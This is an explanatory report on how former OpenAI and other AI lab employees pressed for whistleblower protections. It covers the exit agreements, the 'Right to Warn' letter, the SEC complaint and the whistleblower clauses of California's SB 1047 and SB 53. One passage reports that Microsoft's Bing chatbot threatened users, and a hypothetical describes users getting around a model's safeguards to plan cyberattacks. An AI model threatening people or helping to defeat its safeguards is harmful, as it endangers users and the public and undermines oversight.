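# Former AI lab employees and the whistleblower clauses in California's and New York's AI safety laws

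## Why existing whistleblower law did not cover AI risks

Whistleblower protections are legal rules that forbid employers from silencing or punishing workers for reporting certain matters to certain recipients. Between 2024 and 2026, former employees of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and other leading AI developers pressed state lawmakers to protect people who build advanced AI systems and to make the companies disclose how they manage the dangers of those systems. Their efforts focused on three bills. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed the first, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed a successor, SB 53, a year later. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 without the whistleblower clause in its original draft.

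California already had a strong general whistleblower law when all this began. The former employees' case rested on what that law left out.

### The four parts of a whistleblower law

*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research group Institute for Law & AI, analyses whistleblower laws in four parts: personal scope (who may report), material scope (what they may report), channels (to whom) and remedies (what follows if the employer dismisses, demotes or otherwise punishes the worker for reporting). The first three are conditions for protection, so an employee who takes the right information to the wrong recipient, or reports a serious problem of a kind the statute omits, generally has no claim under it.

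California's general whistleblower law, Labor Code section 1102.5, applies in every industry, and most of the companies that develop the most advanced AI models are headquartered in the state. The institute's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* therefore rates the law as the most important existing protection for their staff. It covers employees, including those whose new employer retaliates for a report they made in a previous job and those whose relative blew the whistle. It does not cover contractors, which matters more in AI than in many industries because AI companies often use contractors for safety evaluation and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses).

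The text that FindLaw gives for 1 January 2025, before SB 53, requires an employee to have "reasonable cause to believe" that the information discloses a breach of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal regulation. An employee can therefore be honestly mistaken and still be protected. The protection applies even if reporting problems is part of the employee's job, as it may be for someone employed to test a company's models. Employees may report to government and law enforcement agencies, public bodies holding an inquiry, their superiors, and colleagues with authority to investigate or correct the problem, but not to journalists or the general public.

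An employer that retaliates owes the employee a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation on top of other remedies, and a court may award lawyers' fees. The employer may also have to restore the employee's job and benefits, according to *Whistleblower Protection Act*, the state's notice to workers as posted by California State University, San Bernardino.

The second part was the problem for AI staff with safety concerns. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which a company under pressure from its rivals trains a new model. A routine internal test shows that a user who gets around the safeguards could have the model plan and execute cyberattacks that cripple infrastructure and cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. The company adds protections that its own staff think are easy to defeat, and it misrepresents the test results in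 public. An employee then reports the real results confidentially to a government agency. After a disaster, a creative prosecutor might find a law that the company had broken. Before one, it is highly uncertain whether the company has broken any law, so it is doubtful that the employee would have any recourse if fired. The "reasonable cause" standard helps much less when nobody can name the law at issue than when an employee misreads the facts.

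Legislators had already closed this gap for other workers. In their comments on California's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) cite a federal statute protecting government employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", a rule for railroad workers who report hazardous conditions, and an Illinois law with wording close to the federal statute's. New York's Labor Law section 740 also covers such dangers. Workers in California could rely on the common law, the rules that judges have built up case by case, which may make a dismissal unlawful if it violates a clearly established public policy. But the Institute for Law & AI notes that even a worker with a lawyer would often struggle to predict how a court would rule.

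Trade secret law had the same gap. A 2016 federal law gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Section 1102.5 does not stop an employer from acting against an employee who breaches trade secret confidentiality.

Contracts could also silence employees, because American courts usually let adults sign away their right to speak. Section 1102.5 forbids any "rule, regulation, or policy" that prevents a protected report. When an early version of SB 53 reused that phrase, the institute doubted that it would cover a non-disclosure agreement with an individual employee. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce such agreements against genuine whistleblowers, but few people want to risk a lawsuit to find out whether theirs would be enforced.

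### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI's agreements with departing staff are an example of the problem with contracts. Equity often made up most of an employee's expected pay at OpenAI, then a private company worth about $80 billion, and employees regarded it as earned once it had vested under the schedule in their contracts. On 17 May 2024, Vox reported that departing staff had to sign a non-disparagement agreement or lose their vested equity, potentially worth millions of dollars. The agreement barred them from ever criticising the company, even on the basis of public facts. According to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, an organisation that supports AI insiders with concerns, it also barred them from acknowledging that the agreement existed, which largely explains why outsiders had not heard of it.

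In a follow-up, the same Vox reporter, Kelsey Piper, described how OpenAI obtained signatures. The separation letter gave people 60 days to sign a release, but in two cases Piper reviewed, the exit documents expired after seven days, and OpenAI resisted requests for more time to consult a lawyer. When one former employee refused to sign and found a lawyer, the company dropped its threat to cancel his equity but told him he would be excluded from future tender offers, the occasional company-run sales where holders of private shares can sell them for cash.

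Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised on 18 May. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known of the provision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month earlier. Piper then published documents that are hard to reconcile with Altman's account. Altman's signature was on incorporation papers from April 2023 that gave the company broad power to claw back equity, and Kwon's was on a separation letter that stated the threat plainly.

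On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled, and would not cancel, any vested equity, whether or not they had signed the agreements. It said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former staff from existing ones, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual" (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses*, 2024). This was a real retreat, but the confidentiality agreements that people had signed on joining stayed in force. In *OpenAI Fallout*, Mowshowitz (2024) doubted that the letter was legally binding and pointed out that it did not change OpenAI's control over tender offers. Asked about tender offers, OpenAI told Vox only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it did not expect this to change. AIWI cites an estimate that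 more than 500 people may have signed the agreements, and counts five who have said publicly that the company released them.

Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, had terms similar to OpenAI's in its standard severance agreements. One of its founders said in July 2024 that the company had been removing them since 1 June and would not enforce the old ones.

### Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders

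Daniel Kokotajlo spent two years on OpenAI's governance and safety teams, working mainly on forecasting. He left in April 2024 and later said he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it tried to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in all areas. On 11 May, six days before the first Vox article, he wrote on the web forum LessWrong that he had refused to sign the exit agreement so that he could still criticise OpenAI, and that the equity he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets valued the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million. OpenAI's later promise covered people who had not signed, so by its terms it covered him. It is unconfirmed whether his comment prompted Piper's reporting.

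In The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*, Kokotajlo also said that he had witnessed a breach of OpenAI's internal safety rules in 2022, when Microsoft gave a few thousand users in India early access to an OpenAI model without approval. If his account is right, the incident illustrates the legal gap, because a company's own safety procedure is neither a statute nor a regulation. An employee who reported the breach would have had to identify a law that it violated before section 1102.5 could help.

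William Saunders, a research engineer, left OpenAI in February 2024 after three years. He had been on its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. His reasons for leaving are less well documented than Kokotajlo's. AIWI records none, but he told the US Senate in September 2024 that AI companies were racing ahead without knowing how to make advanced AI safe, and he asked for stronger oversight and whistleblower protections. Both men were part of a wider series of departures that Fortune (2024) reported in May, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the safety researcher Jan Leike resigned within hours of each other.

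### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo, Saunders and eleven others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Seven of the thirteen had left OpenAI, and four still worked there and signed anonymously. The other two were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who was still at DeepMind and had previously worked at Anthropic. Kokotajlo organised the letter with Daniel Ziegler, an engineer at OpenAI from 2018 to 2021. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, represented the group without charge. The well-known AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

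The signatories reasoned from who knows what. AI companies hold a great deal of private information about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work, have only weak duties to share it with governments, and have financial reasons to avoid oversight. Until governments supervise them effectively, current and former staff are among the few people who can hold them to account, and confidentiality agreements stop those people from speaking to anyone except the company. Whistleblower law does not rescue them, the letter continues, because it concerns illegal conduct, while "many of the risks we are concerned about are not yet regulated". They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

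1. to make or enforce no agreement that forbids risk-related criticism, and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested economic benefits;
2. to set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation;
3. to support a culture of open criticism, in which staff may raise concerns with those bodies and with the public so long as they protect trade secrets;
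4. not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth principle went furthest, because it would leave staff free to go to the public until an adequate anonymous process existed. The signatories accepted that staff should use such a process first once there was one. Compared with section 1102.5, the letter widened the first three parts of whistleblower protection by expressly including former employees, requiring no breach of law, and adding independent experts and the public to the recipients. It did not provide the fourth part, a remedy for staff if a company made these commitments and then broke them.

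OpenAI replied that it already had channels for raising concerns, including an anonymous hotline, and that it agreed rigorous debate was needed. Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, responded more sharply in *The Open Letter*. He had expected the signatories to set out the dangers of AI but found them occupied with "a piece of paper they signed". He thought that if they believed the stakes were so high, they should speak now and accept the consequences, and that as clever people they could write books.

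Hammond was right that the letter disclosed no new danger. It lists risks, from entrenched inequality to human extinction, in a single sentence. But his advice overlooks the signatories' main point, that the people best placed to give details were forbidden to by their contracts. Kokotajlo had already put most of his family's wealth at risk to keep his freedom to criticise, and his original confidentiality agreement still bound him. He told The Markup that some worried employees would turn out to be wrong, and the group wanted independent experts to check their concerns. Ziegler, who said he had not feared speaking up internally while at OpenAI, told O'Brien of the Associated Press that he was less interested in "scolding OpenAI" than in getting all the leading companies to accept more oversight (*Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence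 risks*).

### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

One existing federal rule was relevant to the contracts. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, prohibits companies from impeding people who want to tell it about possible securities violations. In June 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers filed a formal, anonymous complaint, and on 1 July their lawyer, Stephen Kohn, sent the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, a letter that became public on 13 July. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024) reported that the letter alleged OpenAI's agreements had barred employees from communicating with the SEC about securities violations and had made them waive any right to SEC whistleblower rewards. Kohn's firm, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, said in *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure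 Agreements* that the whistleblowers wanted the SEC to fine OpenAI for every improper agreement and to make it tell all past and current employees of their right to report.

The complainants remain anonymous. Their letter refers to "one or more" whistleblowers, so the complaint can't be attributed to Kokotajlo, Saunders or any other named signatory of the June letter. OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to raise issues with any government agency. Kohn told The Washington Post, for *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*, that the SEC had responded, but no enforcement action has become public. The complaint drew attention in Congress, where Grassley (2024), a Republican senator from Iowa, wrote to Altman on 1 August that the agreements might be stifling disclosures to regulators. Even if the complaint had fully succeeded,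 it would have secured only the right to report securities violations to the SEC. That right would not cover reports about a model that could help someone build a weapon, unless the company had also misled its investors.

The June letter had asked companies for promises, and OpenAI had by then made several. Bullock and Arnold observe that these promises did not change the law. OpenAI had been free to propose such contracts, they note, and any other AI company still could. Kokotajlo had his own reason for wanting more than a promise. "I don't think the company should be trusted to follow their own procedures appropriately," he said in August 2024. That month, he and Saunders wrote in support of SB 1047, taking the argument they had made to the companies to California's lawmakers.

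## How the whistleblower clause entered California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, four months before the "Right to Warn" letter. The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), applied to "covered models", which until 2027 meant mainly models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write and follow a safety and security protocol describing how it would test for dangers and control them. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", defined as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear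 weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model doing with little human oversight what would be a crime if a person did it; or other harms of comparable gravity. Developers would also have had to publish their protocols, hire auditors and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

### From March to August 2024

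The whistleblower clause predated the former employees' campaign. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 2 April, describes the clause as it stood on 20 March, when Kokotajlo still worked at OpenAI and Vox had not yet reported on the exit agreements. Under the clause, developers could not stop employees from telling the attorney general about a suspected breach of the bill, or retaliate against those who did. They had to tell staff working on covered models about these rights, and the attorney general could publish a complaint if that served the public interest. As in conventional whistleblower law, the report had to concern a suspected breach, although the bill would have created many new duties that developers could breach.

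The bill's 5 June text had a fuller clause. It defined employees to include corporate officers, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who dealt with a model's hazardous capabilities, and it required an internal channel for staff to raise concerns anonymously. The text came out one day after the letter, so the letter had almost no time to influence it. The Vox articles had been public for nearly three weeks and could have influenced it, but the bill's texts do not record who proposed each change. The clause still protected only reports of non-compliance made to the attorney general.

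By then the bill had passed the Senate by 32 votes to 1 and moved to the Assembly. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat from San Ramon, chaired the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which heard the bill on 18 June. The committee staff's analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), opens with three paragraphs from the "Right to Warn" letter about the risks of AI and the companies' financial reasons to avoid oversight. It misdates the letter by two days and attributes it to OpenAI staff alone. The staff then cited the signatories' complaint that companies have only "weak obligations" to share what they know, and presented SB 1047 as a way to strengthen those obligations. They used the letter to argue for the bill as a whole and did not quote its passage on the gap in whistleblower law.

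The Markup later reported that legislators expanded the whistleblower protections after this committee recommended it. The committee's analysis records only that Wiener had agreed to keep working on expanding them with the Assembly Judiciary Committee, where the bill went next. The amendments explained in the analysis, which included compulsory audits and the removal of an exemption for models that developers judged harmless, do not change the whistleblower clause. All the registered supporters are organisations, and none of the supporting arguments that the staff quoted mentions whistleblowers.

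Wiener kept the promise quickly. An article in The Markup, written before an Assembly hearing in mid-August, described a bill that let employees go to the attorney general or the labor commissioner, the state official who enforces employment law, about any model capable of causing critical harm. The bill had changed only twice since the June hearing, on 20 June and 3 July, according to the California Legislature's record of versions. The change more likely came in the July version, because Wiener had promised to do this work with the Judiciary Committee. After further amendments on 19 and 22 August, the Assembly passed the bill on 28 August and the Senate on 29 August.

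Bauer-Kahan told The Markup that she had helped add the protections because people in the industry reported feeling muzzled by punitive non-disclosure agreements. Since the Senate's version already had a whistleblower clause, she must have meant that she helped widen it. She also argued that the clause should cover more than breaches of law, because AI systems might cause harms that nobody can yet predict and the state should not limit protection to known risks. Her account is the best evidence that complaints from inside the companies changed the bill's wording, but it concerns insiders in general. Her published statement names neither the letter nor anyone who signed it.

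### What section 22607 contained

The final clause, section 22607, bound developers of covered models and their contractors and subcontractors. It protected all employees, whatever their job, and corporate officers. It also protected freelance contractors and unpaid advisers who helped to assess, manage or address the risk of critical harm, so it would have covered the outside testers whom section 1102.5 leaves out. The San Francisco Public Press, comparing SB 1047 with the law that followed it, concluded that the bill would have protected "virtually all workers who come in contact with AI development". That slightly overstates the coverage, because freelancers with no role in managing risk were excluded. The clause did not mention former employees, so whether someone in Kokotajlo's position after April 2024 could have relied on it would have depended on how courts read the Labor Code definition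 of "employee" that it borrowed.

An employee needed reasonable cause to believe either that the developer was violating section 22603, which contained the bill's main safety duties, or that an AI model created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whether by causing it directly or by materially helping someone else cause it. The second ground applied "even if the employer is not out of compliance with any law", which addressed the complaint that the letter's signatories had made in June. In Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical case, a company's tests show that its model can plan crippling cyberattacks. Under the clause, the employee would no longer have had to find a statute that the company had broken, but would still have needed reasonable grounds to believe that the potential harm was large enough. For a cyberattack without mass casualties, the bill set the threshold at $500 million in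 damage. The hypothetical attack causes only tens of millions, so the clause might not have covered the case unless lives were also at stake or the company had breached its safety duties.

The second ground expressly included models below the covered threshold, so a report about a smaller but dangerous model could qualify if the company also had a covered model. But the bill's definition of critical harm mentioned only harms from covered models and their derivatives, which seems to contradict the clause. A court would probably have followed the clause's more specific wording, but an employee could not have been certain of that.

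The clause would have protected only reports made to the attorney general or the labor commissioner. The letter had asked that employees also be able to report to independent experts, and to the public where no adequate process existed. Under SB 1047, the two officials could have released a complaint or a summary of it, or passed it to the governor, if they thought this would serve the public interest. They would have had to remove confidential information and anything likely to endanger public safety. Kokotajlo called the bill a step in the right direction but not enough.

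The final text dealt with contracts better than section 1102.5 or the June version did. It forbade developers to prevent a protected report "through terms and conditions of employment", or by trying to enforce such terms. That wording fits an individual non-disclosure agreement much better than "rule, regulation, or policy" does. The new wording fits OpenAI's exit agreements less well, because a company could have argued that a contract signed on leaving is not a term of employment. The ban also protected only the right to speak to two state offices, so a non-disparagement agreement could still have stopped a former employee from criticising the company in a newspaper.

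The internal channel had its own rules:

- Staff could use it anonymously if they believed in good faith that the developer had broken section 22603 or any other law, had made false or materially misleading statements about its safety protocol, or had failed to disclose known risks to employees.
- The developer had to send the person a monthly update on its investigation and on what it had done in response.
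- At least once a quarter it had to share the reports and its responses with officers and directors whom they did not implicate, and it had to keep the records for seven years.
- Employees of contractors and subcontractors working on covered models could use the same channel. Neither this nor the seven-year rule was in the June text.

The channel offered limited protection, because section 22607 forbade retaliation only for reports to the two officials. An employee who told a manager about a breach of section 22603 could have relied on section 1102.5, which protects internal reports of illegality. An employee who warned a manager about a dangerous but lawful model would have had little protection beyond anonymity. To be safe, that employee would have had to go to the state first, although the letter's signatories had said they wanted a system in which employees could go to the company first.

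An employee harmed by a violation could ask a court for temporary or preliminary injunctive relief, which is an order made while the case is still going on, for example to reinstate a dismissed worker. The attorney general could also sue for damages, lawyers' fees and court orders. The civil penalty was the one in section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, and it applied only where the violation "would constitute a violation of the Labor Code". Because section 1102.5 concerns illegal conduct, the penalty might not have applied when a company punished someone for reporting a lawful danger. Even where it applied, its maximum of $10,000 per violation was small next to the equity that OpenAI had threatened to take from departing staff, so the threat of a court order was probably the more serious deterrent.

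### Testing the clause on the Indian deployment

Kokotajlo told The Markup that if SB 1047 had been in effect in 2022, it would have either prevented Microsoft's early deployment of an OpenAI model in India or led an employee to report it promptly. Taken literally, the claim is wrong, because the whistleblower clause, section 22607, would have imposed duties only on developers of covered models. OpenAI's 2022 model was almost certainly below the threshold. The Assembly committee's staff wrote in June 2024 that the most advanced models of that time had used about a tenth of the computing power needed to qualify.

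It is fairer to imagine the events in Kokotajlo's example with a model large enough for SB 1047 to cover. The bill would have required the developer to implement its safety protocol as written, and the protocol had to make compliance a condition of giving outsiders access to the model. Suppose the protocol said that nobody outside the company could use a new model until a named group had approved it. Giving the model to a few thousand people without that approval would then have breached section 22603, and an OpenAI employee who found out could have reported it to the attorney general. The bill would have addressed such a case by turning a company's internal rule, which section 1102.5 does not recognise, into a legal duty.

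The employee would not have had to show that the model was dangerous, either. That would have been hard to argue, since the committee's staff thought it possible but unlikely that even GPT-4, then among the most capable models, could cause a critical harm. A company could have tried to avoid the problem by leaving the approval step out of its protocol, although the bill required enough detail for a third party to check whether the company was complying.

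Microsoft's role makes the case harder, because the bill placed its duties on whoever trained the model and, on Kokotajlo's account, Microsoft deployed it. OpenAI could have replied that it had released nothing. But developers also had to take reasonable measures to prevent unauthorised access and misuse, and to make sure that contractors working on a covered model followed the protocol. It is unclear whether Microsoft would have counted as OpenAI's contractor. If it did not, and had no covered model of its own, the clause would not have protected a Microsoft employee who reported the deployment. OpenAI might also have argued that the deployment was a test, since the bill's release rules did not apply to "reasonable evaluation" of a model. An OpenAI employee who was wrong on any of these points could still have been protected if they had reasonable cause for their belief.

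The weaker half of Kokotajlo's claim is that the bill would have "prevented" the Indian deployment. No official had to approve a deployment in advance, so the bill would have relied on deterrence. Its largest penalties, which for a first violation could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, applied only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The Markup's account of the deployment mentions neither, though the attorney general could still have asked for a court order. Section 22607 did not require employees to report anything. The company had to report incidents within 72 hours, but only those that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Kokotajlo was right that an OpenAI employee could probably have reported the breach with legal protection, if the model was large enough for the bill to cover. It is uncertain whether the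 prospect of a report would have stopped companies in a hurry, and his own view of how they behave under pressure gives some reason to doubt it.

### Anthropic's amendments and the other companies' silence

Anthropic said it would support SB 1047 if legislators made several changes. One, according to The Markup, was to abolish the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state office that would have reviewed developers' certifications, accredited auditors and issued guidance. Wiener told an audience at Y Combinator, a startup incubator that opposed the bill, that he was open to the idea. The final text dropped the division but kept the Board of Frontier Models, which the Assembly committee had proposed in June to supervise it, with nine members instead of five and the power to approve regulations. Developers would have sent their compliance statements to the attorney general, and an existing body,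 the Government Operations Agency, would have written the regulations.

Legislators made other concessions over the summer. They dropped a rule that developers publish uniform prices for access to their models, and a requirement that developers certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. Y Combinator and more than 130 startup founders had attacked the perjury requirement in a letter as a threat to jail developers. The Markup attributes neither change to Anthropic, and it reports no request from the company about whistleblowers. The August amendments kept the main gains for whistleblowers, which were the second recipient for reports and protection for reporting a danger that broke no law.

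The Markup found that Meta, Microsoft and Google had said little about the whistleblower clause in their lengthy letters to lawmakers. Google declined to comment on the clause, and Meta declined to make its head of California public policy available. OpenAI only pointed to its earlier statement about its own whistleblower policy. The trade associations that the Assembly committee's staff quoted in June objected to vague duties, harsh penalties and the effect on startups, but the quoted passages did not mention whistleblowers.

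The companies' silence on the whistleblower clause does not show that they accepted it. A company that wants a whole bill to fail has no need to attack its most popular part, and arguing publicly against whistleblower protection would have been awkward in the summer after the OpenAI exit agreements came to light. Still, while SB 1047 was before the legislature, these companies offered lawmakers almost no public argument that the clause itself was badly drafted or too broad.

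## The letters for SB 1047 and the companies' replies

On 21 August 2024, a week before the Assembly passed SB 1047, OpenAI came out against the bill in a letter to Wiener from Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer who had explained the exit agreements to staff in May. Kwon wrote that the company shared the aim of developing the most advanced models safely but thought the federal government should regulate them (OpenAI, 2024). William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo replied the next day in a letter to Governor Newsom and the leaders of both houses of the legislature. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) said they were "disappointed but not surprised" by their former employer's lobbying and answered its arguments point by point. The bill's sponsors posted a copy on their campaign site as *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024).

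Kwon did not mention the whistleblower clause. Senator Scott Wiener said in his office's press release the same day, *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), that the company's letter "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill". That is nearly right, but Kwon did object that the bill made state bodies, including the attorney general's office and the new Board of Frontier Models, responsible for risks such as biological and nuclear weapons. He objected to who would enforce the rules and said almost nothing about their content. The same objection would also apply to the whistleblower clause, because the attorney general was one of the two officials to whom staff could safely report, but Kwon did not extend it that far.

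### What the two men knew from inside OpenAI

Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote partly from firsthand experience and partly to give their opinion of the bill. They could speak from experience about the exit agreements, which OpenAI had pressed both of them to sign, and about their reasons for resigning. They wrote that they had joined to make the company's systems safe and left because they no longer trusted it to develop them "safely, honestly, and responsibly". Their claim that OpenAI's GPT-4 model reached users in India in breach of internal safety procedures rests on what Kokotajlo had seen at the company.

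The rest of their case against the company drew on what had already been in the news. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which used OpenAI's technology, had threatened users in public. Jan Leike had posted his complaint about neglected safety work on social media when he resigned. The two also wrote that OpenAI had fired a colleague, Leopold Aschenbrenner, partly for raising security concerns, linking to an article about an interview with him. They conceded that none of these incidents had caused a catastrophe, but attributed this to the weakness of current systems rather than to the companies' precautions.

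William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI months before Kwon wrote the company's letter opposing SB 1047, and they had no inside knowledge of why it opposed the bill. They were drawing an inference from outside when they told Newsom that OpenAI's complaints "don't seem in good faith" and that the company knew federal efforts were no substitute for the bill.

The closest thing to first-hand evidence of OpenAI's intentions is an interview Kokotajlo gave that week. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that the company's opposition was "a betrayal of the plan that we had as of 2022". He said the plan was for AI companies to study the long-term risks, commit voluntarily to certain steps if their models crossed dangerous thresholds, and offer the results to lawmakers as a template. He also said that only about 16 of some 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial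 general intelligence were still at OpenAI, and that its communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what researchers could publish. Goldman cites no document or second insider to support Kokotajlo's recollection. If it is accurate, some people at OpenAI had expected their voluntary commitments to become law.

### Waiting for Congress

Kwon spent most of his letter arguing that the federal government, rather than the states, should regulate frontier models. He wrote that federal agencies have the expertise on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and that states competing for the few available specialists would dilute it. He argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation, while a single national policy would help the United States keep its lead over China. He listed signs that such a policy was coming, including President Biden's executive order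 on AI, the new US AI Safety Institute, and a bill, endorsed by OpenAI, to give the institute the backing of Congress. He wrote that states could usefully deal with narrower problems such as biased hiring and deepfakes.

Saunders and Kokotajlo answered that the existing and proposed federal measures protected no whistleblowers and could not stop a company from releasing a product that would foreseeably cause a catastrophe. They saw no point in waiting for better ones because, they wrote, members of Congress had said openly that they would not pass meaningful AI regulation. They linked to a report about the Republican leader Steve Scalise. If Congress changed its mind, they added, federal law could override California's. Wiener also noted that Congress had not acted and doubted that it would, according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*.

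Later events have supported the former employees on timing. If California had waited for Congress in 2024, it would have waited at least two years. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, five months after Kwon had relied on it. In September 2026, the Office of Senator Scott Wiener still described state laws as the nation's first on AI safety: California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both from 2025, and a 2026 Illinois law that requires outside safety auditors.

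They did not answer Kwon's best point, which was about expertise. A warning that a model could help someone make a biological weapon would have gone to the attorney general or the labor commissioner, and neither office specialises in such weapons. The federal government later built some such capacity. In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) told Newsom that it had formally committed to working with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation on tests of its models' national-security capabilities. Such an arrangement helps the government examine what a company agrees to show it. It does not protect an employee who reports what the company has left out, so it could complement a whistleblower law but not replace one.

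### The predicted exodus

Kwon wrote that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, but he did not threaten that OpenAI itself would leave. He also quoted Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress representing part of Silicon Valley, who saw "a real risk" that companies would incorporate elsewhere or "simply not release models in California".

The former employees called these fears "contrived" and gave two reasons. The first was that moving would achieve nothing, because the bill applied to anyone doing business in California, wherever they were based. Wiener made the same point and called the talk of companies fleeing a "tired argument" (Fortune, 2024). This is a good answer to the claim that developers would move their headquarters to escape the bill, but it doesn't address Lofgren's other possibility, that they might keep some models from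 Californians, or Kwon's claim that talented people would follow opportunity elsewhere.

Their second reason was that OpenAI had "said the same thing about the EU AI Act, but it didn't happen". They were referring to Altman's suggestion in May 2023 that the company might leave the European Union over its planned AI law. This was weak evidence in August 2024, because the law had come into force only that month and its main duties for general-purpose models were still a year away. The evidence became much stronger the following summer. In its August 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI said it was the first American AI company to announce that it would sign the EU's code of practice. It described the code's requirements as similar to many that California was considering.

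Nobody can directly test the prediction that SB 1047 would drive AI companies away, because the bill never took effect. When Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, the Office of the Governor of California (2025) counted 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies in the state, the same number as a year earlier. That figure is weak evidence about the effect of regulation, since no such law had been in force in the meantime. The response to SB 53 is more useful evidence. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) in February 2026 that it was confident it complied with the law, which suggests it was not about to withdraw from the market. But SB 53 has weaker requirements than SB 1047 would have had, so this does not prove that the stricter bill would have driven nobody away.

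### Voluntary commitments

Kwon reminded Wiener that in July 2023 the White House had obtained voluntary commitments on "AI safety and evaluations" from leading companies, including OpenAI. He offered the commitments as evidence that federal policy was making progress and reinforced what OpenAI already did, though he did not quite claim that they made a law unnecessary.

Saunders and Kokotajlo used the same commitments against him. They wrote that AI developers had already agreed to most of what SB 1047 required, in their promises to the White House and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The main difference, they said, was that the bill would make companies show the public that they were keeping these promises, and hold them accountable if they were not. By this argument, OpenAI could not easily call the requirements harmful without casting doubt on its own promises.

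The argument works well for safety testing, the example Wiener also chose, but less well for the rest of the bill. Nothing in Kwon's letter suggests that OpenAI had promised to hire outside auditors each year or to accept a state-enforced right for its staff to report to the attorney general. Those were new obligations, and the second mattered most to people in the authors' position.

In 2024 there was already some reason to doubt that promises were enough. That summer, senators wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it still planned to honour its public commitment to devote 20% of its computing resources to safety research (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). The letter did not prove that OpenAI had broken the commitment, but Saunders later told the Senate that the leaders of his old team, Superalignment, had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed.

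The main difference the two men described has since become visible. Before SB 53, a company accused of abandoning a safety promise risked mainly embarrassment. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener presented SB 53 in 2025 as a law that "codifies these voluntary commitments". In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments, and thereby SB 53, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputes the allegation, which is not a court finding. Fortune reported that a violation could cost the company millions of dollars in fines.

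### Altman's calls for regulation

The two wrote that "Sam Altman, our former boss, has repeatedly called for AI regulation" but opposed an actual bill when one was proposed. They cited his 2023 testimony to the US Senate and a line about OpenAI being ready to "aggressively support all regulation", which they took from the complaint in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. The testimony is the better evidence, since he gave it in public and in some detail. Altman told senators that it was vital for AI companies to meet safety requirements, including testing internally and externally before release and publishing the results. Two Democratic members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, later quoted the testimony in their own letter to him.

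This is weaker evidence of hypocrisy than it seems, because Altman had been speaking to Congress and Kwon wrote that OpenAI supports federal regulation. A company can consistently want a national law and oppose a state one. Yet SB 1047 contained much of what Altman had recommended, including testing, published safety protocols and outside audits, and Kwon did not argue that any of it was a mistake. OpenAI was turning down rules it had asked for in outline because they came from a state, when Congress showed little sign of passing them.

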